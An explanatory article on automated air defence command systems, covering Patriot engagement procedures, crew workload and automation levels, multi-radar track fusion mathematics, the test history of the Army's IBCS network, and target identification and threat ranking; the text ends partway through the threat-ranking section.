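# Automated command and control in air defence and the mental workload of its commanders

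## What does an air defence crew have to do?

Ground-based air defence protects troops, cities and installations against aircraft, drones and missiles. Its basic unit is the battery, which has missile launchers, usually its own radar, and a control post where a few soldiers direct the fighting from displays. A command system consists of the software and data links that join radars, batteries and control posts. It produces the picture of the air on these displays, ranks the objects in it and can recommend which battery should fire. Armed forces want this help because an attack can bring more targets, moving faster, than a crew can handle by hand. The crew is still responsible for the shot, though, and may have only seconds to judge the computer's advice.

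Computer-run air defence began with SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), which the U.S. Air Force brought into service from 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent data over telephone lines to large computers, which turned it into tracks on a screen. Operators picked out targets with a light gun, and the computers helped steer fighters towards them.

Army batteries also became more automated, partly because missiles were expensive. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) recount in *The Human Side of Automation* that gun crews had fired large numbers of shells at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between units. Missiles were too expensive to use this way, so somebody had to pick the best-placed unit to fire one or two at each bomber. Somebody also had to keep friendly fighters in the same airspace out of danger. The Army's Missile Minder system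 could already recommend which unit should take which target, and Patriot, a long-range missile system that the Army fielded in the early 1980s, had some of that logic built in. Over the same decades, the operator became a supervisor who manages a stock of weapons and watches a largely automatic process.

### From radar return to missile

Three soldiers crew a Patriot battery's control post: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications operator (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*). The officer and the assistant operate the system, and the officer's main job is to protect friendly aircraft. One level up, a tactical director and an assistant run the battalion's control post, which coordinates several batteries. Above them, a regional or sector air defence commander directs the air battle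 over a wide area, and an Army fire control officer in the same headquarters passes orders down.

The U.S. Army field manual FM 3-01 (U.S. Army, 2020) gives one sequence of steps for all such engagements. It starts with surveillance, in which radars and other sensors systematically monitor the airspace. Detection comes next, when the radar picks up an object of possible military interest. As further returns come in, the software joins them into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and identity. All the current tracks form the air picture on the crew's displays. If other radars are tracking the same aircraft, the network has to merge their reports.

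Someone then has to establish whose aircraft it is. They usually start with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly pilot's equipment may have failed or may carry the wrong code, and a neutral aircraft has no military code to give. The Army prefers what it calls positive identification, which can combine IFF with visual recognition, electronic emissions and other physical evidence. Without it, crews use procedural identification, in which friendly aircraft keep to agreed routes, heights and times, and any that stray come under suspicion. Commanders also issue hostile criteria, the conditions under which a track may count as an enemy. These include starting an attack, taking an apparent attack posture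 and failing to give a proper friendly code, so a broken transponder can bring a friendly aircraft much closer to being treated as a target.

For aircraft, the battery normally reports what its radar shows, and the regional or sector commander, who knows the airspace plan and has a fuller picture of who is flying, assigns the identity. The U.S. Army acknowledges that a ground unit's own means of identification are often inadequate when all kinds of users share the airspace.

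If the aircraft looks hostile, the crew moves on to threat evaluation, which means ranking tracks by danger and urgency, based on what each is heading for and when it will get there. The crew then handles weapon assignment, choosing which battery fires at which track. A Patriot battalion's control post does both with its computer's help, though in a heavy attack it may leave each battery to plan and run its own engagements.

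The engagement authority, which for aircraft is again normally the regional or sector commander, decides whether to shoot. The order reaches the battery by data link or by voice. Someone in the control post then confirms the target the software recommends, or selects one by hand. The Army requires Patriot crews to fire this way at aircraft, drones and cruise missiles, because these can fly similar paths and are easy to confuse.

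The crew's work continues after launch. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that requires the crew to stop missiles already in flight from hitting, if it technically can. "Cease fire" ends the firing sequence but lets missiles already in flight continue, and is usually given to keep two units from firing at the same target. Finally, the crew assesses the result. If there is time, it fires once, checks the result and fires again if the target survives. If time is short, it may launch two missiles almost together and check afterwards.

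### What the crew may shoot at

Rules of engagement are directives that set when, and within what limits, a force may start or continue to fight. In an American-led operation, the joint force commander approves them for the whole theatre. They always leave a unit the right to defend itself. The most important setting for an unknown aircraft is the weapons control status, which has three levels. Under "weapons hold", a battery may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order from higher command. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at tracks identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

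The difference between the last two matters a great deal to a pilot with a dead transponder. Under weapons tight, doubt protects the aircraft; under weapons free, the same doubt exposes it. (The definitions come from the joint manual JP 3-01, which, as the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records, appeared in a new edition in April 2023, so the present wording may differ slightly.)

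Commanders also decide how far down the chain to delegate the authority to fire. Under centralised control a battery must ask permission for each target, while under decentralised control it can fire without asking, and the higher post watches and steps in only by exception. The U.S. Army expects to decentralise as an attack grows because the batteries then respond faster. It accepts that this may raise the risk of friendly fire (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces). Another mode is called "autonomous operations", a misleading name for readers who know the word from the debate about AI, because it means that a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters and its human commander decides alone under the last rules received.

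### Why the work is hard

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that a Patriot operator has about 15 seconds to reject an automatic engagement. They consider this too little time to identify a false target on the display, or to check through another channel whether the target is friendly.

Those seconds may come at the end of a long shift. Patriot operators in a theatre of war typically serve shifts of 12 to 24 hours, according to Drzymala and colleagues, and little may happen for most of that time. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching and notice a change, tends to decline, and experienced soldiers told the researchers that tired crews rely more on the automation. Vigilance is also hard to train, because soldiers at home seldom serve shifts that long. After a quiet period, many tracks may appear at once, and the crew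 has to work out the situation while already fighting.

Different crews may also see different air pictures. A Patriot battery can receive tracks over Link 16, the radio data network on which NATO and allied forces share them, but it has no authority to transmit on that network. It has to send its own picture through the battalion or through extra equipment. A Patriot control post also cannot send firing orders over Link 16 to a different type of weapon, so it directs an attached platoon of short-range missiles by voice. Whoever hears the order must match it to a track on another display, fed by other radars, which may show the aircraft in a slightly different place or not at all. A battery deployed on its own without the extra equipment can receive tracks but cannot share its own. It then has to rely on procedural rules, and the U.S. Army states that the risk of friendly fire goes up. Much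 the same happens when a sensor, a link or a software function fails or becomes unreliable. Armed forces call it degraded operation when a crew keeps working after such a failure.

In psychology, workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person can give. Performance suffers when workload is very high, and can also suffer when there is too little to do. Cummings and colleagues report a simulation in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 cruise missiles in flight without steering them manually. Performance dropped markedly at 16. An air battle is a different task, so that number does not apply to a Patriot crew, but there is probably also a limit to how much a crew can supervise.

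Situation awareness is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A crew can lose it by missing a track, by misreading one it has seen, or by reading a track correctly but failing to foresee that a friendly aircraft is about to cross the line of fire.

Staff shortages add to the load. The U.S. Army lists five functions for the control post of a battery that fights on its own: overall fire control, air picture maintenance, identification, weapons control, and information flow. Three soldiers can cover these in calm periods, but medium to heavy fighting calls for one soldier per function. The Army acknowledges that a battery does not have enough people for that unless its battalion lends some.

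Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with a mean of 6.9, followed by difficulty combining information into situation awareness, at 5.6. Identifying tracks averaged only 3.8, since most of the soldiers trusted the procedures and the several layers of checking behind them. They added that identification gets harder when the main communications fail or several tasks compete for attention. The rankings are the opinions of a small group and do not measure how often crews make mistakes.

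### Which parts a machine can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a way of dividing such work that automation researchers still use. Cummings and colleagues summarise it as breaking most tasks into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. With the unknown aircraft, the radar sweep and the IFF query gather information. Joining returns into a track and estimating where it is heading are analysis. Choosing a battery and choosing to fire are decisions, and launching and guiding the missile are actions. In a Patriot engagement of an aircraft, machines do most of the gathering, much of the analysis and nearly all of the guidance, while people make the decision. But that decision depends on the machines' analysis. If an officer approves a shot because a track was wrongly classified, the officer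 has made the decision, but the error occurred earlier, during the analysis.

How much of the decision a crew keeps depends on what the system does if the crew does nothing. Thomas Sheridan's scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, has ten levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At level 6 it carries out the suggestion unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. If the crew is distracted or undecided, a system that has suggested firing will therefore hold fire at level 5 but fire at level 6. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting, and the levels differ only in how much information it gives the operator. Military writers often call these three arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop.

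Patriot can work by approval or by veto. Crews engage aircraft by approval, and usually engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode, because there is less time and a ballistic trajectory is hard to mistake for an airliner's. FM 3-01 is not entirely consistent about the operator's part in automatic mode. In one passage the operator "must validate engagements", which reads like approval, and in another the process runs by itself "subject to operator override", which reads like a veto. The Army's land-based Phalanx, a radar-guided gun used against rockets and mortar shells, is closer to full automation. It carries out every step from search to assessment automatically, although its platoon takes its engagement commands from the base it protects.

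A decision aid is software that recommends an identification or an action and leaves a person to accept or reject it. People can misuse one in two opposite ways. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the software did not flag. In air defence, this can kill a friendly crew. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is right or more reliable than one's own judgement, which can let a missile through to the airfield.

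*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, a 2025 article by Grigoraș and Mușat on defence against drones, proposes keeping people in charge of identification, with AI to assist them, but not of firing. Once a person has confirmed that a drone is hostile, the system would automatically pick the weapon and fire. Grigoraș and Mușat argue that operators who must handle each drone separately cannot keep up with a swarm. This is a serious argument about time, but they do not test their further claim that the automated part would be completely free of human error, and people would still have written the software and chosen its settings.

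They also use "AI" broadly, as manufacturers do, to cover at least three techniques. The oldest is the fixed rule, which might label a track a missile if it exceeds a set speed and angle of descent. Patriot has rules of this kind for missiles that home in on radars, and operators set some of the limits themselves. An engineer can read such a rule and see why it labelled a track as it did, but the rule will mislabel any aircraft that meets its conditions.

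Optimisation searches possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated measure, for example the pairing of batteries and targets that lets the fewest attackers through. The best-scoring plan may still be bad advice if the measure leaves out something the commander cares about or if one of the tracks is wrong.

With machine learning, the software derives the rule from examples, such as thousands of labelled images of drones, instead of an engineer writing it. Recognising objects in images is one of the main uses Grigoraș and Mușat have in mind. The software can pick up patterns that no engineer would have thought to write down, but it can also fail on a drone unlike those in its examples. The officer at the display may then have no readable rule to check the software's output against.

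## How are separate radars and batteries joined into one network?

The curve of the earth limits how far a radar can detect low-flying targets. On flat terrain, an antenna 10 m high can detect a cruise missile flying at 50 m only within about 42 km. A radar further forward would detect the same missile much earlier. Integration means joining radars and batteries so that they share tracks and a commander can direct them together. Its main attraction is that a battery can act on what a forward radar has detected.

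Joining radars is difficult because two radars never report exactly the same position for the same aircraft. Software has to work out from these imperfect reports how many aircraft there are. If it gets this wrong, the crew will see an aircraft that does not exist or miss a real one.

Combining tracks from several sensors follows a fairly fixed order, much the same in air defence as in other fields. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), a paper on cars that share sensor data by radio, describes software that first aligns all tracks in time and space. It then groups the tracks that belong to the same object, gives each group a unique number and merges the group into a single track. Ideally, this leaves one track for each real object. An air defence network must also send the merged tracks to every control post.

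### One clock and one map

Each radar measures range, bearing and elevation angle from its own position. The software converts these into shared coordinates, which requires the antenna's exact location and orientation. It also adjusts all tracks to the same moment. If one report is two seconds older than another and the aircraft flies at 250 m/s, the software shifts the older position 500 m along the estimated course before comparing them. This works only if the radars' clocks agree. A clock error of a tenth of a second misplaces that aircraft by 25 m and a ballistic missile descending at 1,500 m/s by 150 m.

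Some constant errors usually remain, and engineers call the process of correcting them registration. *Radar networks* (2020), a review of the field, lists unsynchronised clocks among the causes and warns that uncorrected errors can create several "ghost" tracks for one target. Another common cause is a radar whose north alignment is slightly wrong. Its bearings are all off by the same angle, so the error in an aircraft's reported position grows with distance from the radar.

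To find these errors, the software can take an aircraft that both radars are tracking and subtract one radar's position estimate from the other's. This cancels out the aircraft's true position and leaves the difference between the two radars' errors. Over many reports, the random part of that difference averages out, leaving the constant offset. *Radar networks* describes estimating this offset by least squares if engineers treat it as an unknown constant, or by minimum mean square error if they treat it as a random variable.

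To measure the misalignment between radars, the software needs to know which tracks belong together, but it needs the misalignment to work that out. Some of the work cited in *A Practical Bias Estimation Algorithm for Multisensor–Multitarget Tracking* (2016) addresses both problems at once. When a few airliners are flying far apart, the pairing is obvious and calibration is easy. Calibration is harder in a crowded sky, so a network that has moved its radars just before an attack is at a disadvantage.

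### One aircraft or two?

For each pair of tracks that might match, the software calculates how far apart they are relative to the errors it expects:

d² = Δᵀ(P₁ + P₂)⁻¹Δ

Δ is the difference between the two estimated positions, written as a column of numbers such as metres east and metres north, and ᵀ turns that column into a row. P₁ and P₂ are the covariance matrices of the two tracks, which are tables of how uncertain each position is. Their diagonal entries are the expected squared errors along each axis, and the other entries describe how errors on the two axes vary together. The ⁻¹ marks an inverse, the matrix version of dividing. d² is a squared distance measured in units of expected error, so a 400 m gap between two precise tracks gives a larger d² than the same gap between two uncertain ones.

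The software treats two tracks as a possible match if d² is below a limit. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the same kind of test to match a new radar detection to an existing track, and gives a limit of about 9.21 for two dimensions and 99% confidence. If errors follow a bell curve in two dimensions, random error alone pushes d² above a value x with probability e^(−x/2), which is 1% when x is 9.21. Two tracks of the same aircraft will therefore fail the test on one comparison in a hundred, even if the radars are perfectly aligned. In dense traffic the test can cut the candidates for each track from dozens to a handful, and an assignment algorithm then looks for the best pairing overall.

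Suppose two radars each have an error of 100 m per axis, and the errors on the two axes are uncorrelated. Each diagonal entry of P₁ and P₂ is 100², or 10,000, so each diagonal entry of their sum is 20,000, and d² is the squared distance between the reports divided by 20,000. If the reports differ by 200 m east and 100 m north, d² is 50,000 / 20,000 = 2.5, which is within the limit of 9.21, so they pass. That limit corresponds to a distance of about 429 m between the reports.

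Suppose the second radar's bearing is 0.2 degrees out. At 150 km, that moves its report sideways by about 524 m. Without any random error, d² would be about 13.7, well over the limit, so the software keeps two tracks for one aircraft. Random error would still bring the reports within the limit on about one comparison in five, so the second track might come and go unless the software waits for several results before merging or splitting tracks. At 100 km, the same misalignment shifts a report by only 349 m, which gives a d² of 6.1 and a match. An aircraft flying away from the radar could therefore appear as one track at first, then as two from around 123 km.

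The opposite error is to merge two aircraft into one. Two fighters flying 300 m apart give a d² of 4.5. If one radar has detected only the leader and the other only the wingman, the software will probably merge the two reports and place the track between the aircraft. The crew then sees one attacker instead of two. If one aircraft is friendly and the other hostile, both will get the same label.

Changing the limit or the expected radar errors makes one kind of mistake less likely but the other more likely. If engineers who suspect a misalignment set the expected error to 200 m for each radar, the misaligned reports give a d² of about 3.4 and the software correctly combines them. But it will then also accept reports of two different aircraft up to 858 m apart as a match. Using height, speed, heading and IFF replies helps more, because each can separate two aircraft whose positions are hard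 to tell apart.

### Merging the reports

When the software has decided that two tracks are the same aircraft, it combines them. If their errors are independent, the error of the merged track is

P = (P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹)⁻¹

P is the covariance matrix of the merged track. The inverse of an error can be read as an amount of information, so the formula adds the information in the two tracks and converts the sum back into an error. The merged position is an average weighted toward the more precise track. In the example, 1/10,000 + 1/10,000 = 1/5,000, so the merged squared error is 5,000 m² on each axis, and its square root is about 71 m.

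The gain can be larger with real radars, because they usually measure range better than bearing. Suppose one radar is accurate to 50 m in range but only to 300 m across its line of sight, and a similar one views the same aircraft from a right angle. The merged error is about 49 m on both axes, because each radar's range measurement corrects the other's sideways error. If the two radars stood side by side, the merged sideways error would still be about 212 m.

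All these figures assume that the two radars' errors are unrelated, which is rarely quite true. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) gives three reasons why tracks of one target share errors. First, the target's unpredictable movements affect every track of it. If an aircraft turns while both trackers are predicting straight flight, both tracks will lag behind in the same direction. Second, the radars may have started their tracks from the same assumptions. Third, a merged track contains some of the same reports as one of the local tracks.

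If half of the squared error is common to both radars, the merged error in the example is about 87 m, although the formula gives 71 m. The calculated error is also too small when data travels in a circle. Suppose radar A sends its track to a second post, which merges it with radar B's track and sends the result back. If A's software merges this with its own track as if it were new evidence, it calculates an error of 58 m when the real one is about 75 m. Each further round makes the track look more certain without adding any measurements. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) warns that the merging software must remove this common information, or the track may diverge from the target. When a track looks too certain, the software gives too little weight to new reports, and correct reports can then fail the matching test and start a duplicate track.

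The exact remedy is to calculate how closely the errors of each pair of tracks are related. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* explains that this requires details of each local filter at every merge and a stored value for every pair of nodes. Ten nodes make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. A common alternative is covariance intersection, which gives the tracks weights that add up to one. It remains safe however the errors are related, but *Distributed Estimation for a 3-D Moving Target in Quaternion Space* (2024) points out that it can make the stated error much larger than the true one. With the two 100 m radars, it gives a merged error of 100 m, so the second radar does not improve the stated accuracy. With the two radars at right angles, it still gives about 70 m.

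None of these methods can remove a constant error that every source shares. If soldiers entered the positions of both radars from the same faulty survey, both may place the aircraft 200 m too far east. The tracks will then pass the matching test, and their average will have the same error. A misalignment in one radar can also be too small to fail the test. At 150 km, a bearing error of 0.1 degrees in one radar moves the merged track by about 131 m, while the software reports an error of 71 m. The crew sees a single track and has no reason to doubt it.

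### Numbering the track and sending it out

Every control post must use the same number for a merged track, so that an officer who orders a battery to fire at it and the battery's crew both mean the same aircraft. The aircraft's identity, such as "hostile", is attached to that number. If the software moves the number from one aircraft to another when their paths cross, the identity may move with it. Track errors have contributed to mistaken shootdowns.

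To avoid duplicates on Link 16, only one unit at a time reports each track, normally the unit with the best data. If a unit's software fails to recognise that its track is already on the network, the unit will send the same aircraft again under a second number. Operators call this a dual track, and it appears for everyone who receives the data.

Armed forces can use a shared track in three ways, which differ greatly in how much accuracy and delay they require or tolerate. The least demanding is sharing the air picture. Tracks on Link 16 typically refresh every several seconds, and an aircraft at 250 m/s flies 2.5 km in ten seconds. Software can predict most of that movement if the aircraft holds its course, but if it turns hard, at five times the force of gravity, the prediction will be more than 2 km off after ten seconds. The shared picture is still often accurate enough to warn a crew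 and tell it where to look.

A commander can also direct another unit's fire. The battery that receives the order finds the target with its own radar and guides the missile itself, so it can tolerate a position error of several hundred metres and a delay of a few seconds. The order must still identify the right aircraft, so a 500 m error that is harmless when the next aircraft is 10 km away becomes dangerous when a friendly fighter is 400 m from the target.

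Firing on another unit's radar data is much more demanding, because the battery's own radar may not detect the target at all. The remote track has to guide the missile until the missile's own seeker, a small sensor in its nose, finds the target. For example, a seeker that switches on 10 km from the target and searches one degree to either side of the expected direction would cover about 175 m on each side. That is wide enough to allow for a one-second delay, in which the same hard turn moves the aircraft only about 25 m from its predicted path, or for a track error of 71 m. The misaligned radar's error of 524 m is too large, and the seeker would search the wrong part of the sky. Real limits depend on the missile and the target, and armed forces seldom publish them. The U.S. Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability supports this kind of firing. It combines data from ships, aircraft and Marine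 Corps units into composite tracks for fire control, according to HigherGov's public summary of the programme, *Cooperative Engagement Capability*.

### IBCS

The U.S. Army is combining all three uses in the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which Northrop Grumman developed. A traditional Patriot crew guides its missiles with the battery's own radar. IBCS connects each radar, launcher and control post separately to a network, so that a control post can use any radar or launcher on it. The software also proposes which launcher should fire.

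The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has described the design of IBCS in its annual reports since fiscal year 2016. Soldiers work in control posts called engagement operations centres, which have the same kind of equipment for a battalion and for a battery. The integrated fire control network connects these posts to Patriot radars and launchers and to Sentinel radars, which are smaller and used for short- and medium-range defence. Each radar or launcher needs an interface kit to join the network, and mobile relays extend it by radio to equipment further away. DOT&E expected IBCS to replace Patriot's existing data link structure, and the Army also designed it to replace the Patriot control station and several other command systems.

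Newer weapons depend on this network from the start. According to DOT&E, the Army plans to use its Indirect Fire Protection Capability, a launcher against drones and cruise missiles, in platoons of four launchers with an IBCS control post and a Sentinel radar. The newest Sentinel is supposed to provide "fire-control-quality tracking", meaning tracks good enough to guide a shot (DOT&E, *Sentinel A4 Radar*). DOT&E's public reports do not describe how IBCS matches and merges its tracks, so the equations above explain the general problem, not the Army's solution.

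### Can a battery hit a target it cannot detect?

A flight test in August 2019 gave the most direct evidence. The Army put two Sentinel radars, one Patriot radar and one Patriot launcher on the network at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DOT&E reported that operators used the Sentinels to detect a small target drone standing in for a cruise missile and built a composite track of it beyond the coverage of the Patriot radar. They then launched one Patriot missile, which hit the target near the limit of the missile's range. A Patriot battery could not have done this on its own. The operators also noticed some abnormal behaviour while setting up the launcher.

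The tests of August 2020 were harder, with regular soldiers instead of contractors at the controls and an "enemy" jammer operating (Breaking Defense, 2020). The network included two Patriot and two Sentinel radars (Roque, *US Army's IBCS network cruising through limited user test*). The soldiers shot down two stand-ins for cruise missiles. The jammer knocked out one of the seven relays, but the rest of the network kept working (Defense News, *Army missile defense battle command system takes out cruise missile threats*, 2020). A week later, the Army intercepted a ballistic missile target and a cruise missile target. The system combined Patriot and Sentinel data to guide those shots (Dahlgren, *US Army Completes Second IBCS Limited User Test*, 2020).

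In a later flight test, in August 2025, the Army fired a Patriot missile using data from the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), the radar that is to replace Patriot's own. According to a company statement reported in Taylor (2025), *Integrated Battle Command System tested by U.S. Army*, this was the first live firing with IBCS hardware from the production line. On 2 October 2025, soldiers used IBCS against two manoeuvring cruise missile targets in what Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, calls a contested environment. EDR Magazine's *Integrated battle command system intercepts cruise missiles in key test* adds that the U.S. Navy took part.

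By July 2026 Northrop Grumman had counted 34 successful flight tests in a row, according to its press release *Tested and Trusted*, published on WebWire. This is good evidence that firing on shared data works, but weaker evidence about how often it would fail. Even if the flights had been identical and independent trials, a true failure rate of up to about 8% could have produced the same run of successes. In fact, the software, radars and targets changed between flights, and the company did the counting. Each flight also had only a few targets, and the crews had come to the range to shoot them down.

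### Does the network hold up when soldiers use it?

The first user test, from March to May 2016, shows that a successful flight test may reveal little about the rest of the system. It consisted of three 72-hour periods of continuous operation, two missile flight tests, and laboratory trials in which real equipment ran against simulated attacks. IBCS intercepted its targets in the flight tests, but DOT&E found the software "neither mature nor stable".

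The crews' worst problem was the air picture. During most of the continuous operation, their displays showed several false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to find the real target. The system also had significant trouble with dual tracks and reporting responsibility on Link 16. DOT&E did not publish a cause. Poor registration or matching can produce these symptoms, but so can an ordinary software fault.

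The network was also unreliable. The Army required a 90% chance of running for 72 hours without a failure that stops the system, and IBCS achieved 6%. If failures come at a constant rate, IBCS had one about every 26 hours, compared with about every 680 hours under the requirement. Workstations slowed down and froze, and the median repair took about 13 minutes, long enough for a cruise missile flying at 250 m/s to cover about 195 km.

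On several occasions a relay failed and operators could no longer use the radar or launcher connected through it. This is a drawback of the design. Separate batteries can keep fighting with their own radars when they lose contact with each other, but a launcher that gets its data through a single relay is useless if that relay fails. The 2020 jamming test suggests that spare relays can reduce the problem, at least when the enemy knocks out only one relay.

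The Army postponed its production decision and ran a second user test from July to September 2020. Its five phases were operations against simulated threats, operations against live aircraft, two missile flight tests, packing up and setting up the equipment, and a simulated cyberattack. DOT&E reported from a preliminary analysis that the system had become more reliable and stable, though pandemic travel restrictions had kept its staff from watching the test. In some trials the air picture still differed between control posts, which is a serious fault in a system meant to give everyone the same picture.

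A full operational test followed from August 2021 to October 2022, with simulated battles, live aircraft, three missile flight tests and a cyberattack. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, its entry for fiscal 2023, judges the test adequate to evaluate the system, but the evaluation is classified. The Army received approval for full-rate production in April 2023, so the results cannot have been disastrous, but DOT&E recommended that it correct deficiencies and demonstrate the corrections. DOT&E's entry of the same title for fiscal 2024 repeats the recommendation. These documents do not show whether false and duplicate tracks were among the deficiencies.

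### The large attack

A network matters most when dozens of missiles and drones arrive together, and no test range can stage that with live targets. The Army can spread the equipment across several states, and one five-week test connected more than 20 nodes in New Mexico, Texas and Alabama, according to a company account in Defense Daily's *IBCS Completes Fourth Army Test*. But it has to simulate the attack, and the simulation tools have been a recurring weakness. In 2020, faults in the programs that imitate Patriot radars and launchers made it hard to assess how effective IBCS was. The tools for the 2021–22 test were accredited, meaning they were formally found good enough for their purpose. But every new radar or launcher needs its own simulation, and the problem came back when the Army began to add them.

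For example, the Army tested three prototypes of the LTAMDS radar from July to December 2024, partly with simulated attacks. In *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, DOT&E rejects the accreditation of the simulation, so the test gave no insight into how well the radar works against tactical ballistic missiles, which are among Patriot's main targets. DOT&E also found the radar "not currently suitable", partly because it had low reliability and took too long to set up and pack away.

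DOT&E noted that the Army's first operational test of the new Sentinel radar, from February to April 2025, used neither realistic network configurations nor the weapons that are supposed to fire on the radar's data. The Army then planned to test the radar and its main launcher separately, six weeks apart at the same site, to keep to the radar's production schedule. Separate tests cannot show whether the radar's tracks reach the launcher accurately and quickly enough, which is the hardest part of firing on remote data.

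IBCS began a follow-on operational test in June 2025 to support a decision on equipping regular Patriot battalions. Faults in the simulation tools delayed the start, and the Army could not fix them all in time. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) therefore contains no new assessment of the system. DOT&E planned to finish repeating the simulated battles and then give its assessment in another classified report.

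## How does the software rank threats and choose which battery fires?

Once the network has merged its tracks, the command system can help to identify them, rank the threats and assign the batteries. Each step uses the result of the one before, so a misidentified track leads to a wrong proposal even if the later calculations are sound.

### Labelling a track

An IFF reply is the easiest evidence to use. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) points out that a missing reply may be due to jamming or a faulty transponder. NATO's airspace control doctrine now makes Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF, the standard for entering a theatre of operations. It also lists AWACS, a radar aircraft with a much wider view than a battery, among the authorities that may identify a track.

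The software can also compare a track with filed flight plans and agreed corridors, though an airliner that is an hour late may not match. The radar supplies speed, height, climb rate, turn rate and radar cross-section (how strongly an object reflects radar). These measurements are better for ruling types out than for confirming them. An object flying at 1,000 m/s is not an airliner, but one flying at 230 m/s at 10 km could be an airliner or a bomber imitating one.

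A fixed rule can combine all this evidence. For example, it can label a track hostile if the track gives no valid reply, flies outside every corridor and is descending towards the base. Such a rule ignores how strong each piece of evidence is. Other methods give the evidence numerical weights. NATO has a standard for combining identification data, STANAG 4162, which *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (2016) lists among its references.

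Evidence theory is a family of methods that can assign belief to a group of labels when the evidence cannot separate them. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) gives an example for an aircraft of uncertain identity. The evidence that points only to "friend" adds up to 0.16, while all the evidence compatible with "friend" adds up to 0.73. The two figures for "hostile" are 0.02 and 0.26. The method divides the belief assigned to each group equally among its members to get a single number per label, which gives about 0.40 for "friend" and 0.34 for "neutral". If the display shows only the most likely label, the crew sees "friend" but not the 40% probability the software gives it.

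Dempster's rule, the standard way of merging two such sets of beliefs, can give badly wrong results when they conflict. Suppose one classifier gives 90% to "fighter" and 10% to "airliner", and another gives 90% to "missile" and 10% to "airliner". The rule discards every combination in which the two disagree and rescales the rest to total 100%. The classifiers overlap only on "airliner", so the rule identifies the aircraft as an airliner with 100% certainty, although each classifier gave that only 10%.

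*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) changes the rule to avoid this. When classifiers conflict, its method moves the disputed belief to a group of possible types, so the output stays uncertain. The method was designed for combat aircraft, but a ground battery has the same problem. Four trained classifiers estimate which of eight types the object is from a short stretch of its track, and the software updates the estimate with each new stretch. A set of rules then uses the type and the object's behaviour to label the object hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. If new evidence about intent differs too much from the old, the software starts again, because a pilot can change his mind. On data that the researchers generated themselves, the method identified the type correctly in 88% of cases and the intent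 in 93%.

### When almost every track is harmless

To judge how far to trust a hostile label, a crew needs both accuracy figures like these and the base rate, which is the share of tracks that really are hostile.

A display might show 200 tracks, of which 2 are hostile. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of hostile tracks and correctly clears 98% of the rest, which is better than most published results. On average, it correctly labels 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 tracks as hostile and mislabels 0.02 × 198 = 3.96 harmless ones. The crew therefore sees about six hostile labels, of which only two are correct.

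If 100 of the 200 tracks are hostile, the same classifier gives 99 correct hostile labels and 2 false ones, so 98% of its hostile labels are right. The label looks the same on the display in both cases. With only 2 hostile tracks, nine in ten hostile labels would be right only if the classifier mislabelled no more than one harmless track in 900.

Writing the calculation as odds shows how further evidence helps. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a track is hostile are 2 to 198, or 1 to 99. A hostile label is 0.99 / 0.02 = 49.5 times as likely for a hostile track as for a harmless one. Multiplying the initial odds by 49.5 gives 1 to 2, which is the same one-third probability as before. Suppose that 10% of harmless tracks give no valid IFF reply and that no hostile track gives one. The lack of a valid reply then multiplies the odds by 10, to 5 to 1, so about 83% of the hostile labels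 on tracks without a valid reply are right.

This multiplication assumes that the two kinds of evidence fail independently. A damaged friendly aircraft may lose its transponder and leave its corridor at the same moment, and the classifier may have labelled it hostile because it was outside the corridor. If this happened to all four falsely labelled aircraft, checking IFF removes none of them, and the share of correct labels is still a third.

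### Which threat comes first?

Threat evaluation starts with where each hostile track is going. If the software assumes a straight course, it can calculate when the object will be closest to a defended place, and how close:

t = −(r · v) / |v|²  and  d = |r + vt|

Here r is the object's position measured from the defended place, v is its velocity, and r · v is their dot product, which is negative while the object is approaching. The time to closest approach is t, and the distance at that moment is d. If d is close to zero, t is the time to impact.

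Suppose an aircraft is 40 km east and 10 km north of an airfield and flying due west at 250 m/s. It will pass 10 km from the airfield in 160 seconds. A cruise missile 60 km away is heading straight for the airfield at the same speed and will hit it in 240 seconds. Ranking by distance puts the aircraft first, but ranking by closest approach puts the missile first. Neither method works well when a target changes course. If the aircraft turns towards the airfield at its closest point, it will arrive in another 40 seconds. An error of 10 degrees in a target's heading at 60 km also moves its predicted closest approach by more than 10 km.

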